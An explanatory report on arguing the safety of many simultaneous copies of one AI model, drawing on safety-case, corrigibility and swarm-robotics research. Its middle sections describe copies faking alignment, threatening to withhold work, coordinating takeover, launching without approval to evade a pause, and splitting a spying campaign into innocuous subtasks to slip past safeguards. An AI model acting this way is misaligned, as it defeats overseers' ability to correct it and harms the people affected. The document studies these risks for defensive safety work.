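# Arguing the safety of many simultaneous copies of one AI model

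## Background: safety arguments and identical copies

A company that offers an AI model usually runs many copies of it at once, for different people and different jobs. Arguing that one copy is safe is already hard, and arguing that the whole group is safe is a separate problem because copies of the same model tend to go wrong in the same way. Engineers face a version of this problem in machines with several identical parts, but copies of an AI model can also read one another's messages and act on them.

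### What copies share and where they differ

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights through training, and the weights normally stay fixed after that. To use the model, an operator loads the weights onto chips and feeds in text. The chips use the weights and the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token (a short word or a piece of one). A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and the computation starts again. An agent is a model running in this loop that can also use tools, for instance to run a command or edit a file.

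A copy is one running instance of a model, with its own context and task but the same weights as every other instance. Its context is all the instructions, tools, documents, and messages it has received or read so far. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, count agents in much the same way, as continuously running sessions of a model. One set of chips can run many copies in parallel while keeping their contexts separate. A population is all the copies of one model that a given safety argument covers, such as fifty agents on one project or every session that a company's customers have open.

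*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, a model from the AI company Anthropic. In 28.7 hours, they wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Besides the same weights, the agents had the same command line and file editor, the same mathematics library, and the same list of 60 statements to prove. They used one database to claim tasks and share notes. Each agent had its own sandbox (a sealed-off virtual machine with no internet access) and its own branch of the code repository. One agent had the role of lead, and the other 999 were helpers. The lead's instructions were to split the problem and hand out the parts, so the helpers' contexts would have become less alike as they worked.

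When copies share the same context, random sampling produces much variation in their behavior only if the model is close to undecided. Suppose the weights give a 95% probability to deleting a folder in some context. Each copy draws separately from the same probabilities, so about 950 of 1,000 copies in that context delete it. Differences in context probably matter more. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) points out that minor changes of context can alter a model's path of reasoning, so two copies whose contexts differ by a single document may act differently. An operator has to measure how often they do.

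### How many copies run together in 2026

The question has become practical because companies now run many agents at once. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August interactive agent hours at the company outnumbered employees' hours 6 to 1. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, which makes it hard to rely on such reading as a safeguard. Li and Bye estimate that the chips produced through 2027 could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models. That capacity would presumably be divided among several developers' models.

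Few individual users run teams close to 1,000 agents. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency*, which uses data from a single coding tool, reports that 84% of users run only one or two agents at a time. But a million customers with one session each still add up to a million copies. Nobody designed those copies as a group, and possibly nobody monitors them as one. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* finds that current evaluations mostly fail to measure what agents can do, or are inclined to do, in groups.

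### What a safety case is

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. For example, a safety case for a passenger lift in an office block could argue that the lift is safe because its car hangs from five steel ropes, any one of which could hold it fully loaded, and has a brake that grips the guide rails if it starts to fall.

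The claim might be that the chance of the car falling with people inside is below one in ten million over the next year. The argument is that the car can fall only if all five ropes break and the brake fails. The builder's evidence is load tests on samples of the rope, drop tests of the brake and an inspector's log. The argument assumes that no more than eight people ride at once and that somebody inspects the ropes every six months. Another assumption, which is easy to leave unstated, is that whatever breaks one rope won't break the others. A leaking pipe at the top of the shaft could rust all five. The argument would then fail even though all the evidence, including the load tests, was still true.

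Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objective corresponds to the claim about the lift, and the scope includes the assumptions. They stress that whoever wants to use the system bears the burden of proof, and that the system counts as unsafe until there is a convincing argument that it is safe. The developer must therefore explain why the good practices it followed make the outcome safe enough, since a list of those practices is not a safety case. Typically the developer writes the case, somebody else reviews it, and a board or regulator uses it to make decisions about the system.

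Safety cases developed in industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s had cast doubt on the older approach of following fixed design rules. Critics say that safety cases give false assurance, because an adequate one is very hard to write or review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this complaint and concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

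Buhl and colleagues sketch, only as an illustration, a safety case for an AI model that anyone with a free online account can use. The objective is to keep the probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below 10⁻⁷ per year. They argue from inability, meaning that the system could not do such harm even if it tried, and their evidence includes capability tests and a report by outside testers. The objective covers everything the system does in a year, across all its users. A test of one copy working alone therefore supports it only if the developer also makes an assumption about how the copies' actions combine, and that assumption can fail, as the one about the ropes did.

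### Why the failure rate of one copy is not enough

Two hypothetical populations each contain 1,000 copies of a model. Each copy does one task a day and fails on one day in 1,000. In the first population, the failures are independent. In the second, a condition that occurs on one day in 1,000 makes every copy fail, and no copy fails on any other day.

| | Scattered failures | All fail at once |
|---|---|---|
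| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days with no failure | 37% | 99.9% |
| Days with one or two failures | 55% | none |
| Chance of at least one day in a year with ten or more failures | about 1 in 25,000 | about 31% |

The figures for scattered failures come from the binomial distribution, in which the chance of exactly *k* failures in a day is C(1000, *k*) × 0.001^*k* × 0.999^(1000−*k*). The 31% is 1 − 0.999³⁶⁵, the chance that the bad condition occurs at least once in a year.

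A tester who studies one copy cannot tell these populations apart. Over 10,000 days of testing, the tester would see about ten failures in either case, and more testing would only make the estimate of one in 1,000 more precise. That estimate limits how likely failures are across the population, but the limits are too wide to be much use. If each of *n* copies fails with probability *p*, the chance that at least one fails is between *p* and *np* (or 1, if *np* is larger than 1), and the chance that all of them fail is between zero and *p*. With 1,000 copies and a rate of one in 1,000, the chance of at least one failure in a day could be anything from 0.1% to 100%, and the chance that every copy fails could be anything from zero to 0.1%.

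Whether simultaneous failures are worse than scattered ones depends on how the harm grows with the number of failures. If a single failure is disastrous, for example because one copy gives a malicious user the missing step for a weapon, the population with scattered failures is far more dangerous. It has at least one failure on 63% of days, against 0.1% for the population that fails together. If each failure only costs the operator a $100 refund, the long-run cost is the same. Simultaneous failure is worse when the harm grows faster than the number of failures. Ten failures in a day might overwhelm the staff who correct them, or the operator might be counting on some copies to catch the mistakes of others. A safety case for a population therefore has to state both the average risk and the risk of simultaneous failure. For redundant parts, reliability engineers often summarise the latter in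 a single number, the beta factor.

Copies with identical weights can fail separately or all at once, depending on how the operator assigns their work. Suppose a model fails only on documents with a malformed date, which make up one in 1,000. If each copy works through its own pile of documents, the failures are scattered. If all the copies read the same document each morning, they all fail on any day when that document has a malformed date.

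### Three routes to joint action

The malformed date is an example of the first route, in which copies with the same disposition receive the same input. A shared trigger is an input, date, update or condition that reaches many copies and sets off the same behaviour in them. The copies need no contact with one another, so isolating them does not prevent this kind of failure. The behaviour may not look like a fault in a single copy. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that benign quirks in individual agents might compound into unwanted results for the group. For example, a slight preference for scheduling jobs at midnight is harmless in one assistant, but in 100,000 of them it could bring down a server.

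The second route is through an environment that the copies jointly change and then react to. Before settling on separate sandboxes, the team in Martin's account tried running all its agents on one machine, but had to stop or restart more than half of its 100-agent runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. No agent had to misbehave for this to happen. Copies can also make a shortage worse by how they respond to it, for example by restarting a slow program, which adds to the load. The environment can also be a market. Bisconti and colleagues cite simulations in which agents that were each well aligned (behaving as their developers intended) settled on prices above the competitive level.

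The third route is direct influence between copies, where one writes a message, a note or a piece of code and another reads it and acts on it. Bisconti and colleagues use the term "prompt infection" for the case where one model's output contains an instruction or a bias that the next model accepts as valid and passes on. They leave experiments to later work, as their paper is conceptual. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes a real attack by a group of agents in which some used exploits that others had posted on a shared message board, and might have failed without them. Bariach (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, expects that an agent will sometimes interact with what is in effect its own clone. This matters most when one copy checks another. Bisconti and colleagues warn that a supervising model built on the same foundations as the agents it monitors can inherit their biases and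 so fail along with them.

One way to tell the routes apart is to imagine rerunning a misbehaving copy alone. If it misbehaves again when given only its original input, the cause is a shared disposition. If it misbehaves only when the investigator recreates the full disk or inflated price that the other copies had produced, the cause is the environment. If it misbehaves only when given the other copies' messages, the cause is influence. The routes can overlap, since a shared database is both part of the environment and a place to leave messages.

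The distinction affects what testing can find. Emergent behaviour is group behaviour that arises from interaction and is not visible in a copy tested alone. Only the environment and direct influence can produce it. A test of one copy can expose a fault set off by a shared trigger if the tester happens to try the right input, but it does not show how many copies will meet that input on the same day.

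Removing one way for agents to affect each other can create another. Giving each of the 1,000 agents its own virtual machine ended the competition for memory that Martin describes. But the agents then needed a way to share their work, so the team gave them the database, where any agent could read what the others had written.

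## Stating the claim: which copies, which harms, over what period

Suppose a software company runs 5,000 copies of one coding agent. Each copy completes 200 tasks a day, such as fixing a bug or updating a library, for a total of a million tasks a day. If the company claims only that its agents are safe, nobody can check the claim, because it doesn't specify which copies it covers, which harms it rules out or how long it has to hold.

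In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) propose six steps for making such a claim specific and arguing for it. They modelled the steps on failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering method that lists the ways each part of a machine can fail and traces the consequences. They focus on catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, but a company can use the same steps for smaller harms.

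### The six steps

The developer starts by describing everything it wants to deploy and the setting it will run in. Clymer and colleagues call this collection the macrosystem, which includes people and ordinary software as well as models. Their example is OpenAI's millions of running copies of GPT-4, plus the contractors who review flagged outputs and the procedures for changing the scope of the deployment. For the coding company, the macrosystem would include the 5,000 copies, the program that hands out tasks and the engineers who approve changes.

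In step two, the developer replaces "won't cause a catastrophe" with a list of specific unacceptable outcomes, such as the model's weights leaving the developer's servers. In step three, the developer justifies any assumptions that don't depend on how the model behaves. For instance, outside auditors could try to break into the servers to check that thieves couldn't take the weights without the model's help. The coding company might need to assume that its supplier won't swap in a new version of the model halfway through.

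The developer then divides the macrosystem into subsystems small enough to analyse, such as one copy plus a second model that monitors its outputs. In step five, the developer argues that no subsystem is likely to cause an unacceptable outcome by itself. The argument might be that the model is unable to cause one, that safeguards would stop it, or that it reliably behaves as intended. For very capable future models, Clymer and colleagues also consider relying on the judgement of AI advisers that the developer has already shown to be trustworthy. Step six covers outcomes that arise from interactions between subsystems.

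To get an overall probability, the developer can assign a probability to each claim and combine them. The chance that two things both go wrong is P(A and B) = P(A | B) × P(B), where P(A | B) is the chance of A given that B has happened. If A and B share a cause, P(A | B) can be higher than P(A). Suppose two safeguards each fail one time in 100. If they are independent, both fail one time in 10,000. If they run on the same model, and one fails half the time when the other does, both fail one time in 200. Using P(A) in place of P(A | B) would then understate the risk by a factor of 50.

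Clymer and colleagues warn against a similar shortcut in step five. If each of *n* subsystems had an independent chance *p* of causing an unacceptable outcome, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. They reject this formula partly because a developer who catches one failed attempt can act before the next. The independence assumption is also doubtful for copies of one model.

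### What the group could do that one copy could not

Clymer and colleagues have the developer ask what a group of interacting subsystems could do more easily than one subsystem, and whether the group is able and disposed to do it. They give general examples of collective strategies. Many copies could misbehave at once, leaving staff no time to react to the first attempt before another succeeds. Copies that hospitals or power grids depend on could threaten to stop working, and shutting them down would also cause harm. Copies could also pool what they know to solve a problem that none could solve alone.

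Testing ability at full scale is difficult. Clymer and colleagues think it would be challenging, for example, to train a thousand AI systems to coordinate a takeover of a mock company. They suggest measuring how work quality on a dangerous problem changes as the number of copies rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000. They also suggest estimating how many illicit messages copies could exchange before a monitor caught one, since a simultaneous attack requires the copies to know when to begin. This estimate should carry little weight for identical copies, because a shared trigger could start them all without any messages.

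For disposition, the developer lists possible causes of large-scale correlated behaviour and argues against each. One cause is models that pretend to be aligned while waiting for a good opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues think developers could in principle rule this out by examining a sample of individual copies. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes a case that such a sample could miss, in which a copy with no lasting hidden goal becomes misaligned in one particular context, such as a code repository with a feature that triggers the misalignment. Other copies working in that context are then likely to become misaligned too, so a safety case that relied on models having no consistent goals across contexts would fail.

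All three questions also concern strategies, but a population of copies can do harm without one, for example by overloading a server they all use. The developer therefore has to use hazard analysis to examine what harm the group could cause by accident.

The framework dates from March 2024, and Clymer and colleagues say that justifying the safety of advanced AI is far from a settled science. Developers have since addressed part of the problem in their safety arguments. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anthropic acknowledges misalignment that depends on context in its August 2026 risk report, but underestimates the risk of very widespread correlated failures. The foundation found only two evaluations of groups in system cards, the documents in which developers publish a model's test results: some basic tests of group capabilities for Claude Opus 5, and Vending Bench Arena, a simulated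 competition between businesses.

### Where to draw the boundary

A safety case can cover one product, one company's deployment, everything the developer serves, or a whole sector that uses the model. Each scope leaves something out, and fewer people can collect the evidence that the wider ones need.

| Boundary | What it leaves out | Who can gather the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One product | Copies in the company's other products, even if they use the same servers and files | The product team |
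| One company's deployment | Copies that its customers, suppliers and competitors run | The company, with the developer's help on how the model was built |
| All deployments by the developer | Copies that others run on their own machines, and much of what each customer has connected to the model | The developer, for use that passes through its servers |
| A sector, such as banking | Copies outside the sector that could affect it | A regulator or industry body, if firms report which models they use |

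A safety claim that covers fewer copies is easier to support, but several such claims together may not show that the whole deployment is safe. Suppose a company has ten products built on one model, and each has a safety case that allows up to 50 simultaneous failures. A shared trigger could cause 500 failures across the company without exceeding any product's limit. If staff can handle only 50 at once, the company needs one safety case for all ten products. The claim should also cover copies that review other copies' code, since a fault in the model could affect both the code and the review.

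It also matters which agents the person or organisation making the argument can test and control. In a report for the Australian government, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) sort deployments into three tiers by the rules that interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent and can test, monitor and stop the whole system. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents under a shared agreement, as sellers do in an online marketplace. Each organisation can inspect only its own agents, so only the marketplace operator, or the participants acting together, can test the whole system. In open environments, such as the public internet, nobody has authority over all the agents.

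Finding out which agents share a model gets harder in the same order. A single organisation can look it up. In a federated system, a participant can find out only if the agreement requires the others to disclose it, and in an open environment nobody can verify it. A company may also be in a different tier from the one it assumes. Reid and colleagues describe a service built for human customers who begin sending their own agents. Some of those agents could be copies of the company's own model, which would be missing from its safety case.

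Reid and colleagues' tiers sort agents that interact, so no tier corresponds to all the copies that one developer serves, which can share a fault without interacting. Suppose an update makes a model misread one date format. A thousand customers might each see three or four errors and blame bad luck, while the developer could see several thousand errors that began on the same day. A customer's safety case therefore depends partly on whether the developer is willing to report faults found elsewhere and warn customers about updates.

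The length of the deployment window involves a similar choice. A long window gives the evidence time to go out of date. Reid and colleagues describe a booking agent that passes its tests alongside a handful of others and six months later competes with dozens. Clymer and colleagues would require a new assessment before any extension, as regulators in other industries do when they renew a certificate. A short window can make the risk look small, since a 0.1% risk per 90 days comes to about 0.4% over a year of renewals. The claim therefore has to state the period along with the probability.

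### Why safe parts can make an unsafe whole

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used its model Claude for a spying campaign. The group had Claude break the operation into harmless-looking subtasks, which other copies then carried out. The Cooperative AI Foundation cites this as a case where safety did not carry over from individual agents to the group, since safeguards that checked individual subtasks did not detect the purpose of the operation.

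A mathematical result shows that the same can happen with corrigibility, an agent's willingness to accept correction. The result builds on *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017), which models an agent that can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a person to approve or refuse. An agent that is unsure whether its action would do good has a reason to wait, because the person will probably block a bad action. The agent counts as corrigible if waiting has at least as high an expected value for it as either alternative.

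*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) derives the exact condition under which the agent is corrigible, assuming its belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The person approves an action of value *u* with probability e^(*u*/β) / (e^(*u*/β) + 1), so a larger β means more mistakes. The agent is corrigible when |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β). If σ and β are both 1, it waits for the person when μ is between −0.5 and 0.5. When μ is higher, the agent is confident enough to act without asking, and when μ is lower, it switches itself off.

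They then add a second agent. The two choose at the same time and cannot communicate. Each counts as individually corrigible if it would wait when the other is switched off. The group is corrigible if everyone waiting is a Nash equilibrium (a set of choices in which no agent can do better by changing only its own choice) and no equilibrium contains an agent that would do worse by waiting.

In the example, each agent controls one advertising campaign, and one manager oversees both. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with a variance of 1. On its own, each agent would wait, because 0.48 is below 0.5. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60, so their joint value is 0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂.

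If the second agent launches without asking, the first agent's decision depends on what its own campaign would add, which is 0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂ − *u*₂, or 0.4(*u*₁ − *u*₂). This has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32, so the threshold for waiting drops to 0.16 and the first agent launches too. The same calculation for the second agent gives a mean of 0.576 against a threshold of 0.36. The only equilibrium in which neither agent randomises is for both to launch. If an agent waited, the manager could choose to run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money.

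Corrigibility carries over to any number of agents if the value of their joint actions is the sum of the separate values. A small departure from this can break it. For example, if acting together adds a fixed bonus of 0.15, an agent with a mean of 0.4 waits when alone, but its mean rises to 0.55 once the other agent acts. Agrawal and colleagues report the same failure under several other ways of combining values.

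The agents in this model are idealised calculators with fixed beliefs, and Agrawal and colleagues note that communication could make matters better or worse, so the result does not estimate how often real coding agents would evade a pause. It still shows that a population is not guaranteed to accept correction just because each copy does, so a safety case has to argue for the population separately. Agrawal and colleagues suggest one way to do this, which is to design the system so that values are close to additive. Coding agents that work in unconnected repositories might meet this condition, but two agents racing to merge conflicting changes into one file would not.

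### The claim for 5,000 coding agents

The natural boundary for the coding company is its own deployment, including any copies that other copies start. A serious failure is a task in which a copy destroys data the company needs, exposes a password or key, or puts a change into live use without the required approval. With illustrative numbers, the top claim could read as follows.

> For 90 days, while at most 5,000 copies of one fixed version of the agent work in this company's systems, the expected rate of serious failures is at most 1 in 100,000 tasks, and the chance that more than 50 copies fail seriously within any 60-minute period is at most 1 in 1,000.

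The limit on the average rate allows ten serious failures a day, or 900 over the window, and all 900 could happen in one hour without exceeding it. The second limit is set at 50 failures an hour on the assumption that the company's engineers can find and undo about that many in that time. Reid and colleagues similarly recommend setting a maximum load for human reviewers and slowing or pausing agents when the load exceeds it. If failures were independent, an average of ten a day would practically never produce more than 50 in an hour, so the second limit almost entirely restricts failures that share a cause.

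The company can divide the top claim into subclaims, using the three routes to joint action: shared triggers, a shared environment and direct influence.

| Subclaim | Limit | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The population stays as described | Holds for all 90 days | A live count of copies; a contract that fixes the model version |
| Copies working alone rarely fail | 8 failures per million tasks | Tests, and checks on a sample of real tasks |
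| Working alongside other copies adds few failures | 2 more per million tasks | Trials that compare copies alone with copies in groups |
| A shared trigger rarely makes more than 50 copies fail within an hour | 1 in 2,000 over the window | Tests that give many copies the same input in different contexts |
| The shared environment rarely does so | 1 in 4,000 over the window | Load tests on servers and repositories |
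| Influence between copies rarely does so | 1 in 4,000 over the window | Trials in which testers plant a bad instruction |
| A pause order stops every copy | Within five minutes | Drills during normal work |

The second and third limits add up to the permitted average rate. The limits for the three routes add up to 1 in 1,000, if the company assigns any mixed case to the route that started it. The company can add these limits without assuming that the routes are independent, because the chance that at least one of several events occurs is never greater than the sum of their separate chances.

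The first subclaim needs supporting evidence. Reid and colleagues warn that when an operator stops an agent that has started others, the others may keep running unseen. They recommend capping the number of copies and setting a time limit after which each copy shuts down. Without these measures, the company might be running more copies than its safety case covers, and a pause order might miss some of them.

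The two parts of the top claim need different evidence. If copies working alone completed 375,000 representative, independent test tasks without a serious failure, that would support the limit of 8 per million with 95% confidence. The full population completes that many tasks in nine hours. But a chance of 1 in 1,000 over 90 days corresponds to roughly one event in 250 years, so the company cannot establish that figure by running the agents and waiting. It has to argue from the possible causes of a simultaneous failure, and the argument can cover only the causes that people have identified.

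## Finding hazards that only the group has: methods from robot swarms

To identify possible causes of a simultaneous failure, the coding company can use methods from swarm robotics. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (Schupp, Leofante and colleagues, 2022) defines a swarm as a team of robots that do a job together without central coordination. Each robot senses and communicates only over a short range, and much of the team's behaviour arises from interactions between robots, so engineers can't find every hazard by reading one robot's program.

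Schupp and colleagues give an example in which each robot has a timer that counts up to a limit. When the timer reaches the limit, the robot flashes a light and the timer restarts from zero. Whenever one robot flashes, every other robot multiplies its own timer by a fixed number greater than 1, or resets it if that would take it past the limit. Eventually all the robots flash together, although no rule requires them to. The designers wanted this result, but a similar effect among copies of a model could be a hazard, for instance if thousands of them retried a failed connection at the same moments.

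*A checklist for safe robot swarms* (Hunt and Hauert, 2020) found that researchers had studied particular problems, such as faulty robots and security, but had given limited thought to assessing the safety of a whole swarm. The work on faulty robots is the most useful for model copies because it includes experiments.

### A partly broken robot can do more harm than a dead one

Papers on swarms often claim that swarms are robust because a team of many robots can keep working after losing a few. *Safety in Numbers* (Winfield and Nembrini, 2005) examined this claim using failure modes and effects analysis, the method on which Clymer and colleagues modelled their six steps. The swarm in its case study finds a beacon and surrounds it, as marine robots might surround an oil spill.

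Each robot regularly broadcasts its own identity and those of its neighbours. When a robot loses contact with another, it checks how many of its remaining neighbours are still in contact with the lost robot. If there are too few, it is probably leaving the swarm, so it turns round. A robot that senses the beacon turns round whenever it loses contact with any other robot. This difference in behaviour makes the whole swarm drift towards the beacon.

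Winfield and Nembrini listed six faults: failure of the motors, the communications, the obstacle sensors, the beacon sensor, the control system, or all systems at once. They worked out how each fault in a few robots would affect five swarm behaviours, such as staying together and moving to the beacon. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect, nine had minor effects and six had serious effects. In all six serious cases, a robot stops moving but keeps transmitting, because its motors have failed or a control fault has left it stuck.

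The working robots stay in contact with the stuck one, so the rule that keeps the swarm together also keeps them near it. Winfield and Nembrini call this anchoring. A robot that loses all power also stops moving, but it stops transmitting too, so the others treat it as an obstacle and go round it. Total power loss, the worst failure for a single robot, is therefore the least harmful to the swarm.

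Something similar can happen to copies of a model that claim tasks from a shared database. If a copy crashes and the database detects it, another copy can take over its task. But if a copy loses access to the test server and still reports that it is working, it keeps its task and delays every copy that needs the result.

Winfield and Nembrini also put the two kinds of failure into a formula. If each robot has a probability *p*₁ of motor failure and *p*₆ of total failure, the reliability of a swarm of *N* robots is

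R = (1 − *p*₁)^*N* − *p*₆^*N*

This is the chance that no robot becomes an anchor, minus the chance that every robot is dead. Each extra robot is a spare but also a potential anchor. With *p*₁ = 0.001 and *p*₆ = 0.1, the most reliable swarm has only three or four robots, and a swarm of 1,000 would work 37% of the time. Winfield and Nembrini warn against taking the optimum literally, since their swarm needs more robots than that to function. They use the formula to argue that designers should concentrate on preventing motor failures.

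### Why reliability fell as the swarm grew

In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Bjerknes and Winfield tested anchoring on ten e-pucks, small wheeled robots that sense each other with infrared light. A robot avoids any neighbour that comes too close, and if it hasn't had to do so for 2.5 seconds, it turns towards its estimate of the centre of the swarm. Robots with a clear view of the beacon keep slightly further from their neighbours than robots whose view is blocked by others, and this moves the swarm towards the beacon. A robot's sensor does not detect which direction the beacon is in, so no robot can get there alone, and the swarm needs at least five robots to reach it.

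Bjerknes and Winfield made one or two robots fail and measured how long the rest of the swarm took to get clear of them. They did ten runs for each case.

| Failure | Mean time to get clear |
|---|---|
| None (time to travel the same distance) | 328 seconds |
| One robot completely dead | 387 seconds |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 seconds |
| One robot with only its motors failed | 879 seconds |
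| Two robots with only their motors failed | 1,279 seconds; the swarm reached the beacon in only 6 of 10 runs |

A dead robot delayed the swarm by about a minute, while one with failed motors delayed it by more than nine. Some healthy robots never got away, including as many as three in the successful runs with two failed motors.

They then estimated how larger swarms would perform. The speed of a swarm of *N* robots is proportional to 1/√*N*, and its diameter is proportional to √*N*. On average the swarm has to travel half its diameter to leave a failed robot behind, which takes time proportional to *N*, about 88 seconds per robot. Based on the trials, they assumed that a swarm can recover if no more than 10% of its robots have failed. They took the average time before a robot fails to be eight hours, based on a two-year record of 13 robots.

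The reliability of the swarm is then the chance that at least 90% of its robots are still working after the time needed to get clear. If *r* is the chance that one robot is still working and *k* = 0.9*N*, this is

R = Σ C(*N*, *i*) × *r*^*i* × (1 − *r*)^(*N*−*i*), summed from *i* = *k* to *N*

A swarm of 40 robots needs about 59 minutes to get clear. Each robot has an 11.5% chance of failing in that time, so 4.6 fail on average, but the swarm can tolerate only four. Its reliability is about 0.5, compared with 0.9 for a swarm of 20. If robots ran for 24 hours before failing, a swarm of 70 could reach 0.9. These figures depend on applying a limit from ten-robot trials to much larger swarms and treating every failure as a motor failure.

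The figure of 88 seconds per robot doesn't apply to copies of a model, which don't have to drive past each other, but the comparison between the rate of failure and the rate of repair does. The number of failures rises with the number of copies, while the coding company's engineers can still undo only about 50 an hour. Unless the company adds engineers or makes each copy more reliable, running enough copies will cause failures faster than the engineers can undo them.

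Bjerknes and Winfield conclude that large swarms need something like an immune system, in which robots detect and isolate faulty neighbours. Detection is hard because a robot that keeps broadcasting while it stands still can go undetected, as *Bugs with Features* (2025) points out. Isolation can also cause harm. *Anticipating Degradation* (O'Keeffe, 2025) notes that shutting down faulty robots solves the anchoring problem, but in simulations with narrow corridors, clusters of shut-down robots sometimes blocked the way completely. Sending robots back for maintenance before they failed worked at least as well in almost every test. The coding company should likewise include its own remedies in the hazard analysis, because stopping a copy halfway through a database change, for example, may leave the database locked.

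### How AERoS turns a group hazard into a rule for one robot

Safety standards for robots mostly deal with individual machines. *AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) proposes a six-stage process for arguing that a whole swarm is safe. Its example is a cloakroom for events with 50 to 10,000 guests, where robots store and fetch jackets in small boxes.

In stage 1, the engineers describe the venue, the robots and the job, and list the hazards, such as robots blocking a route that people need. They define each hazard as a condition of the swarm, because the chain of events from one robot's fault, through its neighbours, to a blocked route is often too complicated to break into separate causes.

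In stage 2, they turn each hazard into a measurable requirement. Fewer than 10% of the robots may be stationary outside the delivery area at any time, where stationary means not having moved for more than ten seconds. They also write requirements for a swarm with faults. If half the robots have motor faults, the number of stationary robots may rise by less than 10%, with a looser limit of 20% for the worst case. Other requirements protect the staff. For example, fewer than five robots at a time may ask a trained worker for help. A safety engineer reviewed the requirements for the cloakroom, and the team checked nearly all of them in a simulator.

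In stage 3, the engineers decide what evidence they need. The test conditions have to resemble the venue and include every type of fault, with no bias towards one scenario. The engineers also record what information a robot can get, for example that it receives data only from robots within five metres.

In stage 4, engineers look for rules for individual robots that will make the group meet its requirements, because they can program only individual robots. To limit violent collisions, they could cap each robot's speed or give it a camera. For the stationary limit, Abeywickrama and colleagues require every robot outside the delivery area to move at least once every 100 seconds. But all the robots could obey this rule and still break the 10% limit, for example by standing still together for 90 seconds out of every 100, so the engineers have to check the group requirement separately.

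They do this in stage 5, using a method that suits the requirement. A probabilistic model can estimate how long robots stay stationary, while faulty wheels are easier to study in a simulator or with real robots. In stage 6, they install the swarm somewhere realistic but low-risk, such as a storage area away from emergency routes, with a way to shut down the whole swarm. They also log the differences they expect between the tests and real use.

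At every stage the engineers fill in a template that connects a claim to its evidence, and the completed templates together form the safety case. For the stationary limit, the argument would be that a swarm within the limit leaves routes clear, that this swarm stays within the limit even with faults, and that the tests were enough like the cloakroom for the result to hold there. Each part can fail separately. The first fails if the 10% of robots that are standing still are all in one doorway, because people can't get out even though the swarm meets its requirement.

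A later requirement from the same group deals with this problem by specifying a location. In *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2024), no robot may enter a red zone in front of the fire exit, and no more than one may enter an amber zone extending 50 centimetres around it. A second robot in the amber zone gives warning before anyone's way out is blocked. The group checked the requirement with simulation, formal proof and trials on real robots.

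So far there are example requirements for AERoS but no worked example of the entire process, so there is little evidence about how well it works. It also doesn't cover robots that learn. Its practice of setting limits for the group, including a group with faults, is still useful for copies of a model because it doesn't depend on how the individual members work.

### A guide-word procedure for model copies

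Failure modes and effects analysis starts from a list of parts that can break, which a copy of a language model doesn't have. A group of copies can also do harm when every copy works correctly, and two other engineering methods are better suited to that case. Systems-theoretic process analysis looks for unsafe interactions between working components, as *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains. The analyst draws the system as controllers and feedback loops and considers how each command could become unsafe, for instance by coming too late or not at all.

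The second method is HAZOP, which the chemical and other process industries have used since the 1970s. A team takes each important quantity in a plant, such as the flow through a pipe, and combines it with guide words like "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". According to *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016), the words are meant to stimulate ideas and start a discussion.

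The coding company could combine these methods with AERoS as follows.

1. List the states of the group to avoid, with a number, a place and a time where possible.
2. List what the copies share. This includes components, such as the weights, standing instructions and tool versions, and resources, such as test servers, repositories and reviewers' time.
3. Apply five guide words to each shared item: all at once, too many, none, in step, in conflict.
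4. For each plausible hazard, record a cause and the earliest sign by which it would show.

"All at once" means that many copies take the same harmful action within a short time. "Too many" means that their combined demand is more than a resource can supply, although each request is reasonable. "None" means that no copy does something the group needs. "In step" covers repeated actions that fall into the same rhythm, and "in conflict" covers copies that block or undo each other's work. For the 5,000 coding agents, one entry for each guide word might be:

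| Guide word | State to avoid | Possible cause | Early sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | More than 50 copies delete needed data within an hour | New standing instructions describe a data folder as temporary | The same delete command appears in unrelated repositories |
| Too many | Tests take so long that engineers can't release urgent fixes | Every copy reruns the full test suite after each small edit | The queue grows while the number of finished tasks stays flat |
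| None | An urgent security fix goes undone for a day | A stuck copy keeps reporting that it is working on the fix | A task has an owner but no new code for 30 minutes |
| In step | The login service fails every hour | All copies renew their access keys on the hour | Login requests arrive in regular bursts |
| In conflict | A live service keeps switching between two settings | One copy has a task to cut costs and another has a task to cut delays | The same line of code changes back and forth |

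Only the first row clearly falls under the company's top claim, which counts tasks that end in a serious failure. A security fix that nobody makes isn't such a task, and neither is a full test queue. The company has to widen the claim to include these outcomes or say openly that the claim doesn't cover them, so it should do the hazard analysis before it settles the claim's wording.

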